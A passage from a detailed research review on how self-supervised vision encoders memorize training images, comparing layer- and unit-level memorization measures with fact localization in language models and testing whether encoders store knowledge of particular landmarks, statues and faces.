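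Neither group's experiments test this directly. Meehan and colleagues did not measure how λ affects the agreement between views, and Wang and colleagues did not remove the images with the strongest déjà vu effect. An experiment could vary λ and record the déjà vu score, the SSLMem score, and accuracy on new images that resemble the memorized ones. If both scores fell but accuracy did not, the claim that encoders need such memory would be hard to defend. If only the déjà vu score fell, Wang and colleagues could still be right that encoders need the memory SSLMem measures.

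## Where in the network are remembered images stored, and do language models keep facts in the same place?

SSLMem scores an encoder as a whole, so it doesn't show which weights hold the memory of a photograph. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, extended the idea to single layers and units. They found that image memory builds up through the whole network, and that in a vision transformer the fully connected layers add more of it than the attention layers. Other researchers have traced the facts in language models to fully connected layers too, but the difference between the two kinds of layer in the vision transformer is small. The evidence about language models is also stronger, because much of it comes from changing something inside the network and measuring the effect.

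### Memory from layer to layer

LayerMem repeats SSLMem's comparison of encoders f and g, trained with and without a photograph, after every layer. For N photographs, the score of layer l is

$$\mathrm{LayerMem}(l)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_g^{\,l}(x_i)-d_f^{\,l}(x_i)}{d_g^{\,l}(x_i)+d_f^{\,l}(x_i)}$$

where d is the average distance between the layer's outputs for two views of photograph x_i. If g places the views 0.6 apart and f places them 0.4 apart (invented figures), the photograph scores 0.2. Each layer's output depends on all the layers before it, so Wang and colleagues also subtract the previous layer's score to find out how much each layer adds.

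The table shows their results for a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

| Convolutional layer | 100 random photographs | 50 most memorized | 50 least memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.225 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.246 | 0.599 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

For a photograph that scores 0.308, g places the views about 1.9 times as far apart as f does. For one that scores 0.817, g places them about ten times as far apart.

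No single layer stands out as the one that stores the remembered images. Each layer after the first adds between 0.027 and 0.034. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 showed a similar gradual rise with both SimCLR and DINO.

The photographs memorized most vary from layer to layer. Of the 100 that layer 1 memorizes most, only 16 are also in the top 100 for layer 8, while layers 7 and 8 share 94. The later layers must therefore do more than amplify an effect from the first layer. When Wang and colleagues retrained the encoders from a different random start, 90 of the last layer's top 100 photographs stayed the same.

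The first layer's score is harder to believe. It is almost a third of the final layer's, yet the first layer has only 896 weights, too few to hold a separate trace of each of the 50,000 training photographs. Some of the score may reflect general differences between f and g. The earlier SSLMem experiments had a similar problem, since images that neither encoder had trained on averaged 0.100 instead of 0.

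LayerMem shows that the memory SSLMem detects mostly survives when features are averaged over positions in the image, as most users do. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this averaging lowered the score only from 0.335 to 0.328.

### Attention and fully connected layers

The two main parts of each vision transformer block are an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a fully connected layer, which then processes each patch separately. Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of layer in ViT-Tiny, a network with about 5 million weights, which they trained as a masked autoencoder on CIFAR-10.

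In the last of the network's 12 blocks, the score is 0.281 after attention and 0.303 after the fully connected layer. These scores are close because both include everything the earlier blocks contributed. But from the second block to the last, the fully connected layers add 0.189 in total, while the attention layers add 0.085.

Wang and colleagues conclude that memorization happens mainly in the fully connected layers. But in a standard vision transformer, these layers have about twice as many weights as the attention layers and add about 2.2 times as much to the score, so the gain per weight is nearly equal. The number of weights doesn't always predict the gain, since layer 6 of the ResNet9 adds the most although layers 7 and 8 each have twice as many weights. Still, the transformer result gives little reason to think that fully connected layers are specially suited to remembering photographs.

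### Units that respond to one photograph

UnitMem measures how far a single unit favours one training photograph over the rest. A unit here is either a neuron in a fully connected layer or a channel in a convolutional one. Wang and colleagues make ten altered copies of each photograph and average the unit's activation over them. They then compare the photograph that activates the unit most with the average of all the others:

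$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

If a unit has an activation of 0.9 for the photograph of a woman with a red umbrella and an average of 0.1 for the other photographs, its score is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every photograph scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one scores 1.

High-scoring units appeared in every layer, including the first, although the average score was higher in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues also computed ClassMem, which applies the same formula to each class's average activation. In a ResNet9 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-100, most units in every layer had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem, whereas in the later layers of a supervised network, most units had a higher ClassMem.

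The SimCLR result means little by itself. A class average can't exceed the activation of the strongest photograph in the class, so almost any unit should respond more to a single photograph than to a class. The contrast with the supervised network is more informative. It fits the training tasks, since only the supervised network learns to group photographs by class. Some of the contrast may come from how the two measures are calculated, because UnitMem averages over altered copies and the formula for ClassMem does not.

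To test whether high-scoring units matter, Wang and colleagues switched off 10% of the units in each layer of a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives linear probe accuracy in percent. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Units switched off | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Highest UnitMem | 53.0 | 63.8 | 50.9 |
| Random | 58.1 | 67.0 | 55.7 |
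| Lowest UnitMem | 62.6 | 72.3 | 59.3 |

Removing the highest-scoring units reduced performance the most, but removing random units caused most of the same drop. The order is the same on SVHN, where remembering particular CIFAR-10 images should help little with reading house numbers. This suggests that the high-scoring units detect generally useful visual features, whether or not they also hold memories.

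Replacing whole layers leaves a similar doubt. Wang and colleagues replaced layers in the CIFAR-10 encoder with layers from an encoder trained on STL10. Replacing the three layers that add most to LayerMem cut accuracy from 69.1% to 36.6%, while replacing the three that add least cut it to 59.1%. But the first set has about seven times as many weights as the second, which may explain part of the gap. Size can't explain all of it, because replacing layers 6, 7 and 8, which have even more weights, cut accuracy slightly less, to 39.1%.

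### Selectivity without memory

UnitMem has a basic weakness as a measure of memory because it uses no reference encoder. A unit that detects red umbrellas would respond strongly to the only photograph with a red umbrella even if the encoder had never trained on that photograph.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this objection, that high-scoring units might simply detect wheels. If they did, their scores should collapse on photographs that nearly all contain wheels. The researchers calculated UnitMem for 1,000 photographs from all the classes in STL10, and then for 1,000 photographs of cars. The highest score in the last layer fell only from 0.905 to 0.870, and the average from 0.409 to 0.397.

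This rules out wheel detectors, but not detectors of rarer features. A set of 1,000 car photographs may contain only one car with a striped roof. A unit that detects stripes would then score high without having memorized that photograph.

In another control, Wang and colleagues deliberately inserted a memory. They chose the unit with the highest UnitMem in a trained ResNet18 and trained its layer further on a single photograph from the test set. After 1,000 passes, the unit's score had risen from 0.754 to 0.826. The score of a previously inactive unit rose from 0 to 0.011.

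The scores rose as expected, but the starting value is more revealing than the increase. The unit already appears to have responded most strongly to the test photograph, with a score of 0.754, even though the encoder had not trained on it. If so, a unit can score high without having memorized the photograph. The paper does not make fully clear which images produced the starting score. Calculating UnitMem separately for training and test photographs would resolve this, since only a difference between them would indicate memory.

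Training with differential privacy lowered the average UnitMem score, but some units still scored high at ε = 8, the strictest setting tested. This is another reason for caution, because these units may respond to unusual features rather than store particular photographs. However, ε = 8 is too loose a privacy limit to rule out memorization.

The best evidence for UnitMem is that it agrees with SSLMem, which, unlike UnitMem, uses a reference encoder. Among the top 10% of units in a ResNet9's last layer, five responded most strongly to the photograph with the highest SSLMem score, 0.891. Most of the other photographs that produced a unit's strongest response did so for only one unit. But highly memorized photographs also tend to look unusual, so they might activate selective units strongly regardless of memorization.

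### How a language model retrieves a fact

Researchers who study language models usually call the fully connected layers feed-forward layers or MLPs. Vision transformers use the same design, which *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) gives as two sets of weights with a simple function between them. The layer can be written as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(z)=\sum_i a_i v_i+b',\qquad a_i=\mathrm{GELU}(z\cdot k_i+b_i)$$

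where z is the vector that enters the layer, and GELU is a function that lets large positive numbers through and reduces negative ones to almost zero. Each neuron i has a "key" k_i and a "value" v_i. When z resembles the key, the neuron adds its value to the output. In a simplified case, a key might match the representation of "Eiffel Tower" and its value might add information associated with Paris. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces this key–value account to work by Mor Geva and colleagues in 2021, which inspired many later attempts to read and edit facts in these layers.

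Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account of how language models retrieve facts. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name into its last token (a word or piece of a word). Early feed-forward layers then add attributes of the named thing to the representation at that token, a step called enrichment. Later, the model uses the relation in the sentence, such as "is in the city of", to extract the required attribute at the end of the prompt.

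Causal tracing is the main method for finding where this happens. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. The researcher runs the model normally and saves its internal representations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
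3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved representation at one token and layer, then measure how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers. If "Seattle" rose to 0.5 (an invented figure), the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together because restoring one alone may have little effect.

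Recent experiments repeatedly find that feed-forward layers have strong effects at the end of the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this in four models, along with a second site at the position of the answer, where attention dominates. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge of 100 entities and found that disabling the feed-forward layers reduced the effect more than disabling attention did.

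Attention layers also contribute to recall. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words. Restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.781 of the effect, and restoring the first attention layer recovered 0.238. Restoring both recovered 0.943, while no single feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.03. A fact may therefore depend on feed-forward layers without being stored in any one of them.

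Systems that combine a vision encoder with a language model provide further causal evidence. Venhoff and colleagues tested these systems on questions they answered incorrectly when shown a picture of something, but which the original language model answered correctly when given its name. Copying the early feed-forward outputs from the language model into the combined system recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to randomly chosen positions. The facts that the combined systems failed to retrieve were in the language model rather than the encoder.

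### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, that should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They used ROME, an editing method that slightly changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a false answer instead of the true one.

Tracing effects did not predict where edits worked best. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its change, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

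Part of the reason may be that average editing success exceeded 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch with other editing methods, measures of success and models. When they designed a form of editing that more closely resembled causal tracing, the two agreed better, but an early or middle layer was still a better choice for editing than the layer indicated by tracing.

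Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if the fact were stored in a fixed place, the layer should not change with the wording.

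Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation based on how many layers a fact needs. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts per model, searching for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject's name in each prompt for the model to answer correctly. They fed the remaining layers information about a different subject. For example, the model still had to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" while those layers received information about Bill Gates.

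Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent. The average path had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial representation of the name. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that could do the same job. An edit can therefore succeed by interrupting a necessary step, even if the fact isn't stored there. The experiment doesn't show whether the model normally uses the second set.

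In the vision experiments too, switching off a unit or replacing a layer can damage an encoder because the component performs a necessary step, so the damage doesn't prove that the component stores photographs.

### Neurons for named entities

Some facts may nevertheless have a compact point of access. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for "entity cells", feed-forward neurons that respond consistently to one named person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they used prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They ranked each neuron by

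$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}$$

where z is its activation relative to ordinary prompts. The score is highest for a neuron whose activation is both unusual and steady across the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues then reversed and amplified the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama. This cut a score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing an entity's neuron selectively impaired recall of facts about that entity for 131 of the 200 entities.

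They also replaced names in questions with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for a different entity. The 63.3% figure may be somewhat too high because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

The neurons probably don't represent identity alone. The neuron for Barack Obama stayed top-ranked for most misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris stayed top-ranked across several languages. But Madrid shares its neuron with Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Activation was measured at the last token of each name, so some neurons may respond partly to a shared final word. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models.

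This method looks for a response that persists across different prompts about one entity, whereas UnitMem averages over altered copies of one photograph. It also tests whether the neuron controls recall, which UnitMem does not. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, has neurons that respond to particular named people, but UnitMem was not built to distinguish such a neuron from one that responds to a single picture.

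### Editing memory in vision models

There is much less research on editing vision models than on editing language models. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* describes the existing research as limited and corrects a classifier's mistakes one image at a time, by changing its feed-forward layers. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) instead changes how a classifier treats a whole class, and notes that where to edit vision models remains underexplored. Both change the label a classifier gives, but neither locates a stored photograph in a self-supervised encoder and removes it. A limited search found no experiment that does.

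The closest result is in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained a supervised vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, after giving 10% of the photographs random labels. A network can reproduce these labels only by memorizing the photographs.

Their edit relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights change in a particular direction. Directions that serve many photographs have high curvature on average. Directions that serve only a few have low average curvature, even if those few photographs depend on them heavily. Merullo and colleagues express a weight matrix W in a new set of directions:

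$$C=U_G^{\top}WU_A$$

The columns of U_A are the main directions of the signals entering the layer, and those of U_G are the main directions of the gradients (the training corrections) at its output. Each entry C_ij has an estimated curvature λ_iμ_j, the product of the strengths of its two directions. The researchers keep the entries with the highest curvature, set the others to zero and convert the result back into ordinary weights.

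They applied this to the feed-forward layers in the first and last of the network's 12 blocks:

| Result (%) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled photographs given the memorized label | 81.6 | 3.5 |
| Wrongly labelled photographs given the true label | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| Accuracy on new photographs | 67.0 | 71.7 |

The edit removed most of the false labels and left the network's general ability to classify photographs intact. This is good causal evidence that those feed-forward layers were needed to produce memorized labels. It does not show that attention layers store less of the memorized information, because the edit changed only feed-forward weights. This memory also differs in kind from an encoder's, since it links a photograph to an arbitrary label that the researchers supplied.

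Merullo and colleagues applied the same method to layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model. Exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 74% to 86% of its original accuracy on questions that required it to know a fact, and 93% to 99% when the answer was in a supplied text. Accuracy barely fell on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on companies' chief executives.

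Facts therefore seem to depend partly on the same narrowly used weights as recited text, but they survive much better. Image memory also concerns a single training item, so it is more like recited text than like a stored fact.

Edits that seem to remove a memorized picture from an image generator can fail. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) studied a text-to-image model after other methods had apparently removed memorized pictures by deleting a few weights. The model could still produce many of the pictures when its inputs were slightly altered, and different methods had selected different weights for the same picture. An edit to an encoder would need a similar check, with several crops of the photograph rather than only the one used to find the memory.

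### How far the parallel goes

The shared finding about fully connected layers is weaker than it appears, because these layers contain most of the weights in a transformer block and would be expected to hold most of what either kind of network stores. In language models, interventions on particular neurons and layers provide some evidence beyond what size predicts, but in self-supervised encoders the evidence is a difference in LayerMem that roughly matches the difference in size.

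The depth of storage also seems to differ. In Hochman and colleagues' experiments, the representation of the name needed no further processing after, on average, layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. In ViT-Tiny, LayerMem keeps rising to the last block, where the fully connected layer adds more than in any other block. The comparison is rough because a language model still has to extract the attribute after enriching the name, and LayerMem measures agreement between views, not retrieval.

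The difference in scale also makes the comparison rougher. ViT-Tiny has about a thousandth as many weights as these language models and was trained on 50,000 very small photographs. LayerMem rose similarly in the larger ViT-Base on ImageNet, reaching 0.271 with MAE and 0.275 with DINO, but that network is also far smaller than an 8-billion-weight language model.

A fairer comparison would intervene on a memory that an encoder formed by itself, such as the link between a patch of water and the dam in the same training photograph. Researchers could change one layer at a time and check whether the water's embedding moved away from those of dams while the encoder still recognised other dams. If changes to the fully connected layers broke the link more often than equally large changes to attention, the number of weights alone would not explain the resemblance to language models.

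## Do encoders store particular landmarks, artworks and faces, or only tell them apart?

Self-supervised encoders can tell hundreds of very similar objects apart, but a limited search found no study showing that their weights store knowledge of any particular object. Most of the evidence comes from instance retrieval, the task of finding other pictures of the same object in a collection. *Google Landmarks Dataset v2* (2020) places this task at the fine end of a scale that runs from recognising a building, to recognising a Roman Catholic church, to recognising Notre-Dame in Paris.

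An "instance" in this research can be a product model or a fictional character as well as a single physical object. *Google Landmarks Dataset v2* includes a model of running shoe among its examples, and *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) treats Batman as an instance. The latter paper counts pictures as showing the same object if a human observer could confidently say so.

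### How instance retrieval works

Researchers call the collection the gallery and the new picture the query. As in nearest-neighbour classification, they embed both and compare the query with every gallery picture by cosine similarity. They then rank the whole gallery and check how high the pictures of the query's object come, rather than taking a vote on a label.

The usual score is average precision. If the gallery holds m pictures of the object, and the k-th of them to appear has rank r_k, then

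$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

With two correct pictures at ranks 1 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. Researchers average this over all queries.

A high score doesn't show that the encoder has stored anything about the object, because the gallery supplies a picture of it. Someone who had never heard of the Eiffel Tower could match two photographs of it by comparing them. The encoder needs embeddings that change little with the weather and camera angle but differ clearly between one iron tower and another, and general visual skill could be enough to produce them.

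Stored knowledge of an object might still help an encoder match difficult pairs of pictures. A photograph from under the tower's arches and one from an aeroplane share few visible details, so an encoder might have to learn from many pictures of the tower that the two belong together. *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 objects, deliberately excludes such pairs. It counts two pictures as a match only if their views overlap, so that encoders must rely mostly on visual similarity. This makes it a fairer test of discrimination but less useful for detecting stored knowledge.

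### Landmarks and artworks

Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 on four collections. The Oxford and Paris tests each use 70 queries showing 11 landmarks, and the table gives results for their hard versions. The Met collection contains artworks from the Metropolitan Museum. AmsterTime pairs modern street views of Amsterdam with archive photographs of the same places. All scores are average precision in percent, but the Met score is calculated from a single ranking of the answers to all queries, so confident mistakes lower it more.

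| Encoder | Oxford | Paris | Met | AmsterTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| DINOv2 | 58.2 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| Web-DINO | 31.2 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 30.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.1 | 60.9 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

DINOv3 scored 10.8 points higher than DINOv2 on the Met collection and 7.6 points higher on AmsterTime, but only 2.5 points higher on each of the landmark tests. The AmsterTime result is impressive because shopfronts, vehicles and cameras changed between the two pictures of each place, so the encoder has to match them by what has stayed the same.

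An encoder that is better with categories can be worse with particular objects. SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned images, slightly outperforms DINOv3 when a linear probe sorts ImageNet photographs into categories (89.1% against 88.4%), but its scores are less than half of DINOv3's on three of the four collections in the table.

### The bronze dwarves of Wrocław

Landmarks are large, distinctive and widely photographed on the web. The Polish city of Wrocław offers a harder case, with several hundred small bronze dwarves on its streets, many in series that share one style. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, collected 1,691 photographs of 306 statues from Wikimedia Commons and tested thirteen released encoders without further training. Each photograph served in turn as the query, and an encoder was correct if the most similar of the other 1,690 photographs showed the same statue.

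| Encoder | Correct, all photographs (%) | Correct, photographer withheld (%) | Loss due to photographer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 2.6 |
| DINO | 92.0 | 74.4 | 6.9 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 54.1 | 13.2 |
| MAE | 46.8 | 14.3 | 14.8 |

The first column of results overstates the encoders' performance. Two people took 67.4% of the photographs, so the picture most like a query often came from the same photographer and perhaps the same visit, with the same light and background. Kargın therefore repeated the test after removing every other picture by the query's photographer. This left no matching pictures for 125 statues, each of which only one person had photographed. On the remaining 1,157 queries, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 81.8%.

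Most of that fall came from having fewer reference pictures. When Kargın removed the same number of pictures at random, DINOv2 still fell to 84.5%, so the change of photographer explains the other 2.6 points. CLIP depended much more on pictures by the same photographer.

DINOv2 was right 60.4% of the time when the gallery held only one picture of the correct statue, and 92.2% when it held six or more. An encoder that already grouped all views of each statue together should need only one reference picture. The rise therefore suggests that DINOv2 mostly relies on finding a similar view in the gallery. However, the two figures come from partly different statues, and some may be harder to identify.

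The best evidence on stored identity comes from DINO, which learned from ImageNet alone. ImageNet is unlikely to contain more than a few photographs of these dwarves, if any, yet DINO identified 92.0% of them. DINOv2, trained on about a hundred times as many images, scored only 1.1 points higher. An encoder therefore doesn't need to have seen the statues in training to do well on this test. DINOv2's larger lead with the photographer withheld could come from some exposure to the statues or from better general features.

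MAE's results show that remembering photographs and telling objects apart are different abilities. In the membership tests described earlier, MAE encoders showed strong signs of retaining their training images, but in Kargın's test MAE failed on more than half of the queries. The comparison is imperfect because the encoders in the membership tests had trained on small collections, and because Kargın averaged MAE's patch outputs to get an embedding, a form in which MAE features often work poorly.

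Only 13.8% of DINOv2's errors were mix-ups within a family of similar statues, although its most frequent confusion was among the three groups of "pillar dwarves" on three streets. It misidentified statues in such families about as often as other statues (6.9% against 6.8%). In some photographs, the statue occupies only a small part of the frame.

So the encoder may sometimes recognise a statue's surroundings. Among pairs of statues that competed for the same query, those that DINOv2 confused were about twice as likely to stand within 100 metres of each other as those it did not (11.9% against 5.5%). Limiting the gallery to the statues standing nearest the correct one also improved accuracy less than limiting it to the same number of random statues. This disadvantage vanished when Kargın shuffled the statues' positions on the map. Neighbouring statues may resemble each other, or their photographs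 may show the same wall or pavement, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

The embeddings also leave out some useful detail. With the photographer withheld, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.5% when LoFTR, a separate program that matches small features between two pictures, helped choose among the ten best candidates.

### Statues missing from the gallery

A search always returns the nearest picture, even if the gallery contains no picture of the query's statue. A phone guide would need to detect such cases and decline to answer. Kargın tested whether a threshold on the highest similarity could detect them, by removing every photograph of the query's statue. A threshold that accepted 90% of queries whose statue was in the gallery also accepted 38.3% of queries whose statue was missing with DINOv2, 21.6% with DINOv3 and 67.4% with CLIP.

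A better rule is to accept the best-matching statue only if it leads the runner-up by a large margin. This reduced false acceptance to 19.6% for DINOv2 and 7.7% for DINOv3, but the accepted answers for statues in the gallery still include some wrong names.

These results provide little evidence about whether an encoder can register that an object is familiar. A statue counts as "known" if the gallery contains pictures of it, so deleting those pictures makes it "unknown" without changing the encoder's weights or the query's embedding. Even a landmark that appeared in thousands of training images would count as unknown if nobody had put it in the gallery.

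The threshold tests how alike two pictures are. To find out whether the encoder itself distinguishes familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, a researcher would have to compare the embeddings of objects that were in the training set with those of objects that were not, without using a gallery. The statue study shows that the ordinary similarity score cannot replace this comparison, but it does not rule out a difference in the embeddings.

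### Faces

General encoders are much weaker on faces than networks built for them. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, report that CLIP and DINOv2 identify faces well above chance without further training but fall short of dedicated face networks, especially in difficult conditions. Their own measurements cover CLIP and DINOv3:

| | LFW (%) | CP-LFW (%) | TinyFace (%) |
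|---|---|---|---|
| PetalFace, a face network | 99.6 | 93.2 | 75.7 |
| CLIP | 96.9 | 79.3 | 38.2 |
| DINOv3 | 85.4 | 62.7 | 48.4 |
| Humans | 98.3–99.2 | 81.2 | not given |

In LFW, the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing would be right half the time. CP-LFW makes the task harder by using faces turned in different directions. In TinyFace, the task is to find the right person among many low-resolution faces, and the score is the share of queries for which that person ranks first.

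DINOv3 clearly beats CLIP on the dwarves and clearly loses to it on LFW, so an encoder can be good at telling apart objects of one kind and poor at telling apart those of another. DINOv3's 62.7% on turned faces is not far above guessing. After Metz and colleagues trained it further on faces, bodies and objects, its best LFW score was 97.0%. The network can therefore learn to separate faces, but its original training did little to reward this. CLIP's training may have rewarded it more, because the captions often name the people in the pictures.

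In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, Li and Shi (2026) ran a harder comparison on AgeDB, which has photographs of the same people at different ages. They stored one photograph of each person, then tried to identify each person from a different photograph. They used either ArcFace, a network built for face recognition, or the internal image vectors of Qwen2.5-VL, which combines a vision encoder with a language model.

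| People stored | ArcFace | Qwen2.5-VL's own vectors | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Qwen2.5-VL's vectors contain information about people's identities, but their accuracy falls faster as the number of people grows. This is only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders, because Qwen2.5-VL also learned from text.

Li and Shi's system also shows how little information about identity the weights need to hold. Each person occupies one row in a memory bank attached to a language model. Adding a row registers the person and deleting it removes them, without changing the weights of the face network or the language model. Dedicated face networks are useful because they can separate people who were not in their training data. Even ArcFace's 0.95 therefore measures how well it tells people apart, while the bank records who has been registered.

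### Were the test objects in the training data?

An encoder can have entity knowledge of a landmark only if its training data showed that landmark, so the contents of the training set matter. For DINOv2, the developers published an unusually detailed list. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, used several landmark and art collections in building the training set:

| Collection | Its own images | Use in DINOv2's training set | Images added |
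|---|---|---|---|
| Google Landmarks v2, training part | 1,580,470 | Included directly | 1,580,470 |
| Google Landmarks v2, training part | 1,580,470 | Four similar web images for each | 6,321,880 |
| Met, training part | 397,121 | Similar web images | 1,000,000 |
| Oxford | 4,993 | Similar web images | 1,000,000 |
| Paris | 6,322 | Similar web images | 1,000,000 |
| AmsterTime, modern | 1,231 | Similar web images | 960,000 |
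| AmsterTime, archive | 1,231 | Similar web images | 830,000 |

Together these make up about 9% of DINOv2's training images. Oquab and colleagues first discarded web images that were nearly identical to pictures in the tests. For the smaller collections, they then sorted the remaining web images into 100,000 groups by appearance and drew from the groups that matched more than three of a collection's pictures.

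DINOv2's training data should therefore contain few copies of the test photographs, but it very probably contains other photographs of the Oxford and Paris landmarks. Their number is harder to estimate because the published list gives only totals, and a group that matched pictures of one Oxford college might consist of photographs of that college or of old stone buildings in general. The same uncertainty applies to individual artworks in the Met.

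By contrast, Oquab and colleagues blurred identifiable faces in the web images before training, so DINOv2 had much less opportunity to learn what particular people look like.

The choice of training data has a large effect on landmark scores. Web-DINO has about six times as many weights as DINOv2, but it scores 27 points lower on Oxford and 4.3 points lower on Paris. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes Web-DINO's training images as general web data, in contrast to DINOv2's sources, which are close to the test tasks. One possible reason for the smaller gap on Paris is that general web data contains far more pictures of the Eiffel Tower than of Oxford colleges. That would fit the idea that encoders benefit from training on images of particular landmarks, but the two encoders differ in too many ways to establish it.

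Siméoni and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained the same kind of encoder on different selections of images, with a shortened schedule. The encoder trained on unselected images from their Instagram pool scored 63.3 on Paris. The one trained on images chosen to cover visual concepts evenly scored 85.2, although this selection did not use the landmark collections as examples. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet's categories was slightly lower, at 79.4% compared with 80.1%.

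The even selection could have helped by including more pictures of Paris landmarks, or by training the encoder to make finer distinctions of every kind. Accuracy also rose from 70.1% to 81.3% on iNaturalist 2021, a test of plant and animal species. Knowledge of individual objects can't explain that gain, because species are categories. The encoder probably got better at fine distinctions in general, which would account for at least part of the improvement on Paris.

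Overlap can also arise when researchers build a test. Psomas and colleagues took all 750,000 images in their collection from LAION, a public set of captioned web images used to train many encoders. Some of those encoders may have trained on the same photographs that appear in the test, and remembering them could raise their scores.

### What the date rule in ILIAS controls

ILIAS uses only objects that could not have appeared on the photo-sharing site Flickr before 2014, because they did not yet exist or nobody had made them public. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues chose such objects to keep the scoring accurate, not to test encoders on unseen objects. They mixed 4,715 pictures of their 1,000 objects with about 100 million Flickr photographs collected in 2014, which were too many to check by hand. If one of those photographs had shown a test object, the scoring would have treated a correct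 match as an error.

They applied the rule strictly. They rejected a building in Gothenburg finished in 2011, and they rejected a newly bought coaster because it showed a well-known van Gogh painting.

The rule keeps the objects out of the gallery's background pictures and older training sets such as ImageNet, but not out of later training sets. Web-DINO's images, for instance, come from web crawls between 2021 and 2023 and could include any building or public statue completed in the meantime. The researchers took most of the test photographs for the study, so a model is less likely to succeed by remembering the images than it is with pictures from LAION.

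Encoders also score low on ILIAS. The large version of DINOv2 scored 15.3%, and the best encoder, a version of SigLIP 2 with an added linear layer, scored 31.3%. Many of the objects in ILIAS are small and surrounded by clutter.

### Comparing seen and unseen objects

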